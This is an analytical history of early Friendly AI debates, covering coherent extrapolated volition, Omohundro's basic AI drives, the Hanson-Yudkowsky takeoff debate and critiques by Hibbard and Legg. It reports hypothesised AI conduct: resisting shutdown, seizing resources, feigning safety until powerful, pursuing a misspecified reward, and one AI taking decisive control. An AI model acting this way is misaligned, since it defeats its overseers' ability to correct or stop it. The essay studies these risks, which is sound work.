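He had considered the risk of a fundamental mistake and built careful arguments for accepting it. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce it. He had also been comparing his caution with his rivals', when even the most careful project in the world could kill everyone. Other researchers told him that he could not know their designs would fail. He thought this was like asking how he could be sure they would not win the lottery. He argued that a builder who does not know the rules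 cannot estimate the penalty for not knowing them. Only a policy could have saved him in his earlier ignorance: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

This sounds like a break with the 2001 rule on when to release an imperfect AI, but the same arithmetic can produce both. Let d be the chance that an AI built now causes a disaster, d′ the chance if its builders first take time to learn more, and w the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. Building now is the safer choice only if

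d < w + (1 − w) × d′

Suppose research would reduce the danger to 20 per cent. If d is 30 per cent, the builders should go ahead if w exceeds 12.5 per cent. If d is 99.9 per cent, they should wait unless w exceeds 99.875 per cent. The main change was in Yudkowsky's estimate of d. The case for waiting also requires that research lower the danger before somebody less careful finishes, which Shane Legg doubted.

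Stopping was embarrassing because, Yudkowsky wrote, audiences and fellow researchers respected people who had code or who said they would write some once they had funding. They had no category for someone who intended to build a general AI, could not yet do it, and was trying to find out what was missing. He admitted that he had shared this attitude and that it had helped keep him from stopping earlier.

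He did not give up on AI as a route to the Singularity. In a message of 9 December 2002, which one reader of the essay quoted, he said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He offered his ideas to anyone who could find at least $100 million a year to get started. But he thought humanity was paying too little attention to support such projects, and computers were getting faster.

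Another reader thought the new policy was absurd. He compared it to spending a lifetime thinking about how to write the Great American Novel and then writing it, and said that a position nobody tests can never fail in public. This is a real drawback of the policy, because outsiders could no longer judge the institute by whether its programs worked. A defender answered that a robust theory of Friendliness would have to cover details down to the working code, since a simple numerical overflow might raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰.

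### What should a superintelligence want?

A builder who has to know that the result will be good needs some idea of what "good" means. Bostrom took up this question in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he described superintelligence as the most important invention people would ever make. He thought it could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its motivations would be up to its designers. He had drawn the same distinction between moral thinking and motivation for Yudkowsky in 1998, but Yudkowsky rejected it at the time.

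Bostrom wanted designers to give the AI philanthropy as its "supergoal", the goal that all its others serve. They might deliberately build it to serve a small group instead of humanity, or they might get the goal wrong by accident. His example of such an accident became the most famous in the field. As in Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis, nobody intends any harm, but an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making them.

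Bostrom also considered whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He expected somebody to build it eventually, and thought it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnological war. Although his paper strengthened the case for caring about an AI's goals, he concluded that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. This was close to Yudkowsky's position in 2001.

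### Coherent extrapolated volition

"Philanthropy" still has to be turned into a goal for a machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued that programmers should not try to define that goal themselves. He pictured human values as a sum of several hundred drives, U₁ to U₂₄₅. A programmer who installs ten moral principles might roughly copy the first ten drives, but the AI would ignore the other 235 and might, for example, keep people safe at the cost of their liberty. The principles would also preserve the programmer's moral mistakes. Yudkowsky noted that black Americans had been made to sit at the back of the bus until recently, and he assumed that later generations would find something equally shocking in the present.

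He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions. In his basic example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky called his volition. The AI would carry this reasoning much further, asking what people would wish for if four things were different:

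| People would have… | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|
| known more | Fred asks for box B once he knows where the diamond is |
| thought faster | Someone with a complicated plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one after another week's thought |
| been more the people they wished they were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred is never a reason to kill and would later be horrified |
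| grown up farther together | People influence one another's opinions, as they would not if each decided alone in a padded cell |

An AI cannot predict people's extrapolated wishes with certainty, and Yudkowsky called this uncertainty "spread". He used "muddle" for contradictory wishes, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" was how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and he called this agreement "coherence". The strength of a wish counted as well as the number of people who held it, so a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent.

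He wanted the AI to require much more agreement before steering humanity towards something than before preventing something. In his example, people's distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop people destroying it. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, he thought a young AI should call a programmer or shut down.

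The extrapolation was meant only as a starting point, which he called an initial dynamic. Its main task was to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be another AI, a constitution or nothing at all. He therefore rejected the apparently gentler plan of giving each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective process could still hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual processes could not rewrite the rules that divide them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

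### Removing the motive to fight

In 2000 Yudkowsky had added a fallback morality partly so that people who wanted to live would have no reason to oppose his project. By 2004 he was trying to remove a wider motive for conflict. If the first superintelligence will enforce its programmers' values, everyone with different values has a reason to sabotage the project or to finish first. That reason is weaker if the programmers give their own opinions no more weight than anyone else's.

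Yudkowsky's test case was a group of al-Qaeda programmers who can build a Friendly AI and are afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. Their advice must be able to correct even his deepest errors, and he will accept it only if they would follow it too. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to act on what he would want if he knew more and thought better, and to include the rest of the world in case his own errors went too deep. Yudkowsky then took this advice himself.

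The argument appeals to fairness, but self-interest can support the same conclusion. Suppose that two equally strong projects each value their own ideal future at 100 and the other's at zero. If haste gives the winner a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected value of racing is 0.5 × 0.7 × 100, or 35, for each project. If cooperation cuts the risk to 10 per cent, a shared outcome is better for any project that values it at more than 39. A project that sees no value in anything short of its own ideal will still race. Yudkowsky excluded such projects from his argument by considering only people with enough moral caution to fear their own mistakes. He said he did not know whether even they would find something to fight over.

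Agreement may also depend on nobody knowing the result. The imagined terrorists accept the plan partly because they expect better-informed people to become Muslims, while an atheist may accept it because he expects the reverse. At least one of them is wrong, and whoever learns that he is wrong has a motive to interfere. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not want the terrorists to find out that everyone would end up an atheist.

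Yet he also thought that someone might have to look at the predicted outcome, and suggested a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would examine it and return a single yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off before it took irrevocable action, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves. If they disliked it, they could try another starting point, but he would allow perhaps three attempts in total. Choosing among three options gives a programmer log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

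### Yudkowsky's reservations

Yudkowsky was open about how unfinished the proposal was. Two days after writing it, he changed his mind about the rules on coherence because he thought they might make a bad starting point too hard to replace. He left both versions in the text. He said that he might scrap the idea in 2005, that the technical challenge might be too hard, and that some of the problems he was working on might be "impossible or ill-defined".

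Yudkowsky also worried that perhaps only 20 per cent of humanity was nice or would become so, and that the other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone do whatever they liked with their own computers, including creating conscious beings to torture. A reader named Christian Rovner wanted to rule this out in advance. Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights, because he thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world. He also said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. That left the Last Judge as the main protection against such a majority, but FAI theory had not yet settled whether there should be a Last Judge.

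Predicting people might itself cause harm, because if the AI modelled them in enough detail, the models might be conscious. To avoid this, the AI would have to use cruder models, which might distort its predictions, especially about what counts as a conscious being. He asked readers to raise the matter again in a year.

Yudkowsky considered choosing a goal for the AI harder in theory than keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, but easier than specifying any goal that does not accidentally wipe out humanity. Arguing about what people would want was more fun than either of the other problems, so he banned speculation about it on the SL4 mailing list except by donors to the institute. A donation of $10 allowed 48 hours of speculation, and $1,000 allowed it until the Singularity.

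### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky restated the case for a wider audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Yudkowsky called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI when announcing a draft, and asked people to redirect their links to it from *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky left out controlled ascent and wisdom tournaments, and now emphasised how easily people believe they understand an AI when they do not.

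He divided failures into philosophical and technical ones. A philosophical failure is an attempt to build the wrong thing, so that even success would not help anyone. His example was an AI programmed to bring about communism. Many early communists were idealists who had not seen the example of the Soviet Union, and they predicted that workers would be happier and work shorter hours. An AI whose goal was happier workers could drop communism when that prediction failed, but it would carry on if its programmers had made the means, communism, its goal instead of the end.

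He contrasted this with programmers in a world where people invented computers before telescopes. They might believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, but an AI they had taught to learn from evidence could correct them. The hope behind the 2004 proposal was that an AI could also correct its programmers' morals.

A technical failure happens when code does not do what its programmers expect. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who later criticised coherent extrapolated volition. Hibbard wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and later machines to have that happiness as their basic goal. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiling face as human happiness. If so, a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

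Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that he could find no first-hand report, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (Gwern, 2011) treats the story as a legend. His argument requires only that such a failure be possible. While an AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its makers intended. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it can pursue the same goal without pleasing anyone. This could happen after years of honest testing, without the AI having deceived its programmers.

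Yudkowsky therefore thought that watching an AI behave well was not enough to know it was safe. His model was the way engineers prove that a chip with 155 million transistors will work, with people guiding the proof and a simple program checking each step. He hoped an AI could check changes to itself in a similar way and so keep its goals through any number of them. He considered neural networks a poor basis for this because nobody could see how they reached their decisions. He feared the field would perfect methods that could produce a powerful AI but not a Friendly one, and then have to redo thirty years of work. Developers have since built the leading AI systems from neural networks.

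### Why so many goals would be dangerous

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that an AI could be dangerous even if its goal were more ordinary than making smiling faces or paperclips. In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, he wrote that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. More energy and materials help with almost any task, and an AI cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. Even a robot built to play chess might resist being turned off and take resources that belong to others, unless its designers took great care.

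Omohundro's argument filled a gap in Yudkowsky's case. In the chapter, Yudkowsky had told readers to resist making claims about what all AIs would want, since possible minds differ so widely. That variety suggests that an AI picked at random will not be kind, but it does not show that the AI will take anything people need. Omohundro gave a reason to expect that it would. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used his argument to claim that an AI might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because it had a better use for that energy than keeping humans alive. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because it could not reach its goals if people destroyed it.

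Omohundro described tendencies that designers could counteract, so his argument doesn't rule out a Friendly AI. It applies most clearly to systems that consistently pursue a goal in the outside world. An AI that pursues several goals inconsistently, or stops when it finishes a limited task, has less reason to gather resources.

### The chain reaction and the first mover

In the *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain why an AI might improve suddenly after years of slow research. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a chain of fissions dies out. At 0.9994, one fission leads to an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − k), or about 1,700 fissions. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and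 its output doubled every two minutes for as long as he let it run. The physicists had added material steadily, and the two values of k differ by only about a tenth of one per cent.

Yudkowsky thought the same might be true of an AI that improves itself, with k as the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. In his view, people who used the slow progress of AI research to judge how fast such an AI would improve were confusing the speed of the physicists with the speed of the reaction. The analogy shows that steady work can have a sudden result, but not that AI will pass the threshold or stay above it. Yudkowsky and his co-authors acknowledged in 2010 that an AI will probably make the easiest improvements first, and that k may then fall.

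He also specified more exactly what it would take for the first AI to decide the future. The first AI to cross some threshold must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly, and to protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly. The threshold might be self-improvement with k above 1, or a narrow lead in a race. For example, one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before another, get nanotechnology six hours before it, and disable its research.

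Under these conditions, one careful group could succeed by itself, but it would have to succeed at the first attempt. Yudkowsky thought this difficult but still easier than changing the politics of the whole world, which he judged far harder than raising $100 million. He added that if no sharp jumps in intelligence occurred, people should be able to switch to making most AIs Friendly, perhaps with laws to penalise researchers whose AIs cause damage. He had also become less hostile to regulation, which in 2000 he had planned to evade from offshore. He still would not argue for limits on supercomputers, but he said he would make no significant effort to fight them, because he did not expect careful builders to need such machines.

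### Hanson's UberTool

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a decisive first AI, and Yudkowsky answered him. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began with tools in general and did not mention AI. Some tools help improve other tools, and sometimes a group of them improves in a circle, with A helping to improve B, B helping C, and C helping A. These bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a promising circle of tools and keeps nearly all its improvements secret. It plans to keep improving its tools until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.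 He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the potential of computers, the most powerful invention of his century, years before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team to act on it. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

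Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart do much better. He argued that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of makers and users. If AI is like this, no small team can develop it alone in secret, and a project that cuts itself off from everyone else's improvements falls behind. Hanson asked why people who found UberTool implausible should believe that a single AI, or a small team of AIs, would improve itself and take over the world.

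He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when someone can easily seize a valuable resource. It is narrower when information leaks, competitors share standards, and firms buy parts from one another, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. One early form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, which he thought was a good sign for the future.

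His list also suggests an alternative to trying to make the first AI perfect. People could use shared standards, antitrust law, or large ownership stakes between firms to make it less likely that any one AI will dominate.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool sounded implausible. He said he would be especially suspicious if it talked about return on investment, because a company that really expected to take over the world would not act that way. He thought its invention would have to be on the scale of the human brain to be believable, and that farming was too low a standard.

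He accepted Hanson's list of conditions and added three. The first was the difference between competitors' designs, since an AI with an unusual structure may be unable to use what others learn, and they may be unable to copy it. The second was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over while Engelbart had not. Engelbart's team had better tools each year but designed them with the same brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer. The third was that people can share a good idea without losing it, but an AI that takes over the Internet's poorly defended computers can keep others out.

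Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates the others, because he used the word for what an AI does with its power, not for how much it has. Hanson changed the wording but was less persuaded by Yudkowsky's forecast. He replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would build on past successes more effectively than human teams with tools.

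Engelbart's failure is good evidence that foresight and self-improving tools are not enough for a takeover. It is weaker evidence about a tool that can replace the whole team, because Engelbart's tools could not do that. Yudkowsky identified a real difference, but he did not show that it was large enough for a takeover.

If an industry produces 1,000 small insights a month that everyone can use, and one project's AI produces 10 more that the project keeps secret, the project advances only 1 per cent faster than its rivals. If its AI produces 10,000 a month instead, the project advances eleven times as fast. Hanson is right as long as the rest of the world produces most of the insights, even if a single project is very good at improving itself, but Yudkowsky is right if one system can produce more than everyone else combined before others have a similar system.

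### What would count as evidence

The conditions that both men accepted suggest what to look for:

| Observation | Would favour Hanson | Would favour Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The leading project's advantage | Rivals keep catching up | It grows once AI does most of the research |
| Where progress comes from | Many firms making small improvements | A few changes of design, or the leading AI's own work |
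| Whether improvements spread | Firms copy, buy or license them | They work only in the system that produced them |
| What each improvement leads to | Fewer than one further improvement of the same size | More than one |

A fast takeoff would not by itself prove Yudkowsky right, because if AIs improved rapidly but constantly traded their improvements, the whole economy could speed up without any one of them taking control. But faster progress does make a given lead more valuable. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival is 19 per cent more capable if capability doubles every two years, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Hanson's mechanism would then have to work much faster, with secrets leaking in days instead of months.

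The last row of the table is probably the most informative, because the others could change abruptly. Years of close competition would support Hanson, but they could also occur if k were still slightly below 1. Fermi could calculate in advance that his reactor would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers, but nobody in 2008 could make a similar calculation for AI research.

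## How researchers of general AI replied, 2001 to 2012

Hanson doubted that one AI could pull far ahead of the others. Some people who hoped to build general AI thought one might, but rejected Yudkowsky's plan for other reasons. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the plan ignored politics. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected any team that solved Friendliness first to lose the race. Ben Goertzel, whose company Novamente was working on general AI, did not believe theorists could solve the problem before they had early systems to study.

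### Who would choose the AI's values

Yudkowsky had opposed regulation in 2001 partly because he expected the best researchers to run the most advanced projects. Hibbard answered in May 2003 that the researchers would not be in control. They would publish their breakthroughs, sell them or make them as employees, and a government might seize them, as the American government had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machine on a researcher's desk. The owners of those computers would give the AIs their own values, which meant profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Hibbard thought that only a strong public movement could force these organisations to protect everyone's interests, through laws and an agency to monitor AI development. He compared such laws to those on dangerous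 cars, household chemicals and pollution.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that giving an AI any chosen set of values takes a very deep understanding of minds, and that anyone who has it could just as easily give the AI values that represent the whole species. He thought a company that tried to build an AI for profit would be dangerous because it lacked this understanding and might destroy the world by accident. He did not believe rules could help, because no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written them themselves.

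Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all. Three were about power. They were that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that their strength depends on how much computing power someone buys, and that everyone's AI improves gradually at about the same rate. The other three, about control, were that programmers can reliably give an AI any values they like, that government inspectors can read those values from its design, and that the public's conflict of interest with the builders matters more than the builders' competence.

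The assumptions about power do not fit Hibbard well. Hibbard (2001) had predicted in *Super-intelligent Machines* that intelligent servers would tend towards monopoly. Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb, states that a network's value grows with the square of the number of people connected to it, so doubling the users quadruples the value. He expected one or a few enormous minds to be in intimate contact with everybody, which is fairly close to Yudkowsky's single dominant AI.

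Their underlying disagreement was about control. Who employs the programmers hardly matters if nobody can give an AI the values they intend, but once programmers learn how, their employers can tell them what to do with the skill. Yudkowsky trusted that no one able to master the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard had good reason not to rely on this hope about experts' character. His prediction about hardware has also held up, since the companies that build the leading models today spend billions of dollars on computing.

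Yudkowsky allowed that AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement might be a matter for ordinary politics. Goertzel suggested that much of the argument depended on how quickly the Singularity would develop. If it takes years, voters and regulators have time to act. The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. He came away thinking that its members had contempt for the democratic process, and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

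### Undefined terms and an incomplete mind

Hibbard's second charge was that the SIAI Guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so any wealthy organisation could define them for its own purposes. Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete and called it alarming that he did not have the full specification. He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. But he did not accept that tighter definitions would restrain a hostile company, because he saw no chance of forcing Friendliness on someone who opposed it.

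Hibbard's third charge concerned the period before an AI becomes superintelligent. *Creating Friendly AI* proposes that an AI learn what Friendliness is by separating human minds into layers, some common to everyone and others varying between people. Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence could do this, and that until then the programmers would choose the values that guided the AI's learning. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not be acting in the real world, but that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with the power to veto instructions. This makes sense as a precaution against an immature AI, but because the programmer has an employer, it also supports Hibbard's first charge.

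Hibbard's last charge was that the institute had the wrong model of intelligence. He thought Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind adjusts its probabilities as evidence comes in, was necessary but not sufficient. He put more weight on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties which behaviour to repeat. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and compared a non-Bayesian form of reasoning to a perpetual motion machine. This missed part of the objection. Hibbard had claimed that knowing the laws of probability does not tell anyone how to build a mind that can learn about the world with limited computing power, not that a mind could reason well while breaking those laws.

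### Machines that want people to be happy

Hibbard based his own design on learning. In 2001 he rejected laws for robots like those in Asimov's stories because laws are ambiguous and need interpretation, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes as a lawyer does. A machine that learns needs values to guide its learning, and he chose human happiness. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness. Programmers would then build that ability permanently into more powerful machines, which would learn to predict future happiness and act to increase it. He wanted these machines to have no values that served their own interests, because people could not understand such a mind well enough to tell whether those values were affecting it.

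Hibbard saw that a careless formula could be lethal. Suppose that three people rate their lives at 8, 8 and 2 on a scale that goes down to −10. Their average is 6, and a machine that maximises the average could raise it to 8 by killing the third. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard suggested counting people after they die at the lowest possible value. In this invented example, the killing would then lower the average to 2. The change would also give the machine a very strong reason to keep people alive against their will. Hibbard wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, so that the machine would focus on the people who most needed help. He also wanted long-term happiness to count for more than immediate pleasure. He left the final choice of formula to a political process.

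In the same paper he gave up the idea of permanently fixing how the machines recognise humans and their happiness. The world would change, especially once such machines were influencing it, so he thought it safer for them to keep learning what humans and their happiness look like. One set of processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. Another would learn how to act, and would be rewarded by those people's happiness.

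### The argument about smiling faces

In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky nevertheless based his example of a galaxy full of smiling faces on the 2001 version. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused him of preferring drama to truth. He wrote that the example requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. He also objected to the story about the army's tank detector because he had never proposed using that kind of neural network.

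Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, denied that the mistake came from stupidity. He argued that a neural network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks if it had learned from the same photographs. The result looks foolish only to someone who knows what the programmers wanted. Programmers cannot teach a young AI that tiny smiling faces do not count, because it has not yet made any. Once it is a superintelligence, a vast number of them will outweigh people's frowns.

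The fullest version of his argument survives in a reply from Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, which quotes it at length. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns from 15 labelled items. Three are human smiles, which count as good, and the rest are dogs, cats, boats and a car, which do not. Later it meets 18 new items, among them two human smiles and three smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it has learned:

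| Rule the AI might have learned | Errors on the first 15 items | What it counts as good among the new 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Human smiles are good | None | Two human smiles |
| Anything shaped like a smile is good | None | Two human smiles and three smiley faces |

The new items don't show which rule the programmers meant. If any pattern of labels is possible, the 18 new items can be sorted into good and bad in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways, all logically consistent with the first 15 labels. The AI's learning method has to favour the right one. Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart, which any superintelligence could do, and classifying them the way people want.

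Hibbard accepted this wording but thought human agreement could solve the problem. People rely on one another to classify things in roughly the same way, and almost all agree that a smiley face is not a human being. He thought an AI rewarded for classifying things as humans do would learn to agree. Yudkowsky had already asked what would stop such an AI from counting tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement.

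Hibbard's revision improves on the original, because people can correct an error they notice in time. But it is partly circular, since the people who decide what counts as human are those the AI already recognises as human. If it ever admits ten billion talking machines to that group, they will outnumber everyone else and confirm that it was right. On the central point, Yudkowsky had the better argument. An AI could correctly predict that people would object to the smiley faces and still have a reward that counts those faces.

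Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning must fail to produce intelligence, or whether it could produce intelligence but must then fail at Friendliness. Yudkowsky said he considered it inadequate for intelligence, and Hibbard replied that in that case it was no threat. Hibbard's complaint about how far the argument went was fair, because the smiley-face example shows that a reward can go wrong in a way that tests do not reveal, but not that every possible reward will.

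Hibbard repudiated the permanent recognition proposed in his 2001 paper and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it. Yudkowsky said he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods, but could not think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result about the value of information. So by 2006 the institute had replaced its 2001 design with a demand for a design whose builders could know in advance that it would stay Friendly, and its critics were now arguing against that demand.

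### Could anyone prove that an AI is Friendly?

That demand made proof important. Suppose that an AI rewrites itself 10,000 times, and that each rewrite has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of damaging its goals. The chance that they survive is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

After 100,000 rewrites, the chance that the AI is still undamaged is less than one in 20,000. So good odds at each step are not enough for an AI that keeps changing, unless it can detect and repair the damage. A proof that covered every rewrite at once would solve this, as long as its assumptions were true.

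In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard attacked what Yudkowsky later called coherent extrapolated volition and doubted that anyone could prove an AI would keep its goals. He cited Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, but the statement that one particular program keeps its goals may not be among them. He also relied on the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human. Penrose's argument assumes that people can see that their own reasoning is consistent, which few logicians accept.

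Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a bigger problem for the institute's plan, because it shows that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that approves a successor only after proving that its reasoning is sound could therefore never approve one that reasons from the same axioms. The designers would need some other justification for each version to trust the next.

Legg published two blog posts in September 2006, "Friendly AI is bunk" and, six days later, "Unprovability of friendly AI". *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) cites them for the point that a proof that an AI is Friendly needs a formal definition of Friendliness, which is harder to write than it might seem. Also, no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a specified thing. Builders can avoid this limit by choosing a program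 they can analyse, just as engineers choose a bridge whose loads they can calculate. It is an open question whether a program simple enough to analyse can also be intelligent.

Goertzel thought a general AI could not be proven safe, at least on computers that anyone could afford. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he considered a possible path to a provably safe AI, but it would need far too much computing power to run. His work on practical designs had convinced him that a general intelligence with limited resources must be somewhat unpredictable. He and his co-author Joel Pitt added that a proof about behaviour in the real world would need a formal description of the world, and that physicists do not yet have a complete theory of it. If physicists revise their theory, the proof may no longer apply.

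Nintil's *On the possible futility of friendly AI research*, a later blog essay, gives a more practical reason for doubt. It predicts that someone experimenting with very advanced machine learning code will unexpectedly find that the system has become superintelligent. In that case, the builders would have had no finished design to prove anything about beforehand.

Together, these arguments make a good case that a proof would take a very long time, though none of them shows that it is impossible. Legg's objection in 2008 was about how long a proof would take.

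### The race objection

In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg told Yudkowsky that he saw two risks in the institute's plan, which, as he understood it, was to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Without a concrete design to work on, the theorists would probably miss something important. They would also probably not be first, since he expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI. When Yudkowsky resisted, Legg said more bluntly that the institute's work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity, because it was one small group among many, had set itself a harder version of the problem than the others, and allowed itself fewer methods.

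Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2005. He could not imagine the institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft and the American and Japanese governments. Even if it did, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its members with prison if they went on working or publishing. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who was treated this way when he tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. He also asked how an AI would stop others from creating a superintelligence if it found no coherent human volition and so declined to create one itself.

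Yudkowsky first answered that Legg had divided the work in the wrong place. He argued that doing the right thing is what the whole system is for, so friendliness cannot be added to a finished AI as a module. A researcher on Friendly AI is therefore working on general AI, with large parts of the range of possible designs ruled out as unstable. He also answered that the difficulty of a problem does not depend on how much time anyone has: "You're not being graded on a curve." He compared the problem to a sheer blank wall, and said that researchers would not see what it required until they stopped thinking about their rivals and the time they had left.

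Vladimir Nesov told Legg that reaching a destination faster is pointless unless you know it is a good one, and that beating a rival matters only if your own result would be better.

A small calculation shows where they differed. Let r be the chance that a careless rival's AI turns out safe. A team that solves Friendliness first has a chance a of winning the race, and its AI is then safe with probability S. A faster team that settles for partial safety has a chance b of winning, and its AI is safe with probability s. Working out Friendliness first gives humanity the better chance if

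a × (S − r) > b × (s − r)

As Nesov said, speed multiplies only the improvement in safety. If makeshift precautions achieve nothing, s equals r, the right-hand side is zero, and the second team's speed does not matter. Legg was thinking about a, the chance of winning, which he considered close to zero. If r is 1 per cent, a team with a 2 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of safety improves humanity's prospects by 1.78 percentage points. A team with a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of safety improves them by 1.8 points. With these invented figures, the two strategies are almost equally good.

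Both results are also very small, because someone careless still wins most of the time. If the rivals' own chance of safety rose from 1 per cent to 5, humanity's prospects would improve by a further three or four percentage points whichever strategy the careful team chose. One commenter therefore asked how the whole field could move in a direction where its best research was compatible with Friendliness. One reason for pessimism, Legg said, was that most of the AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of safety was nuts, including those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades.

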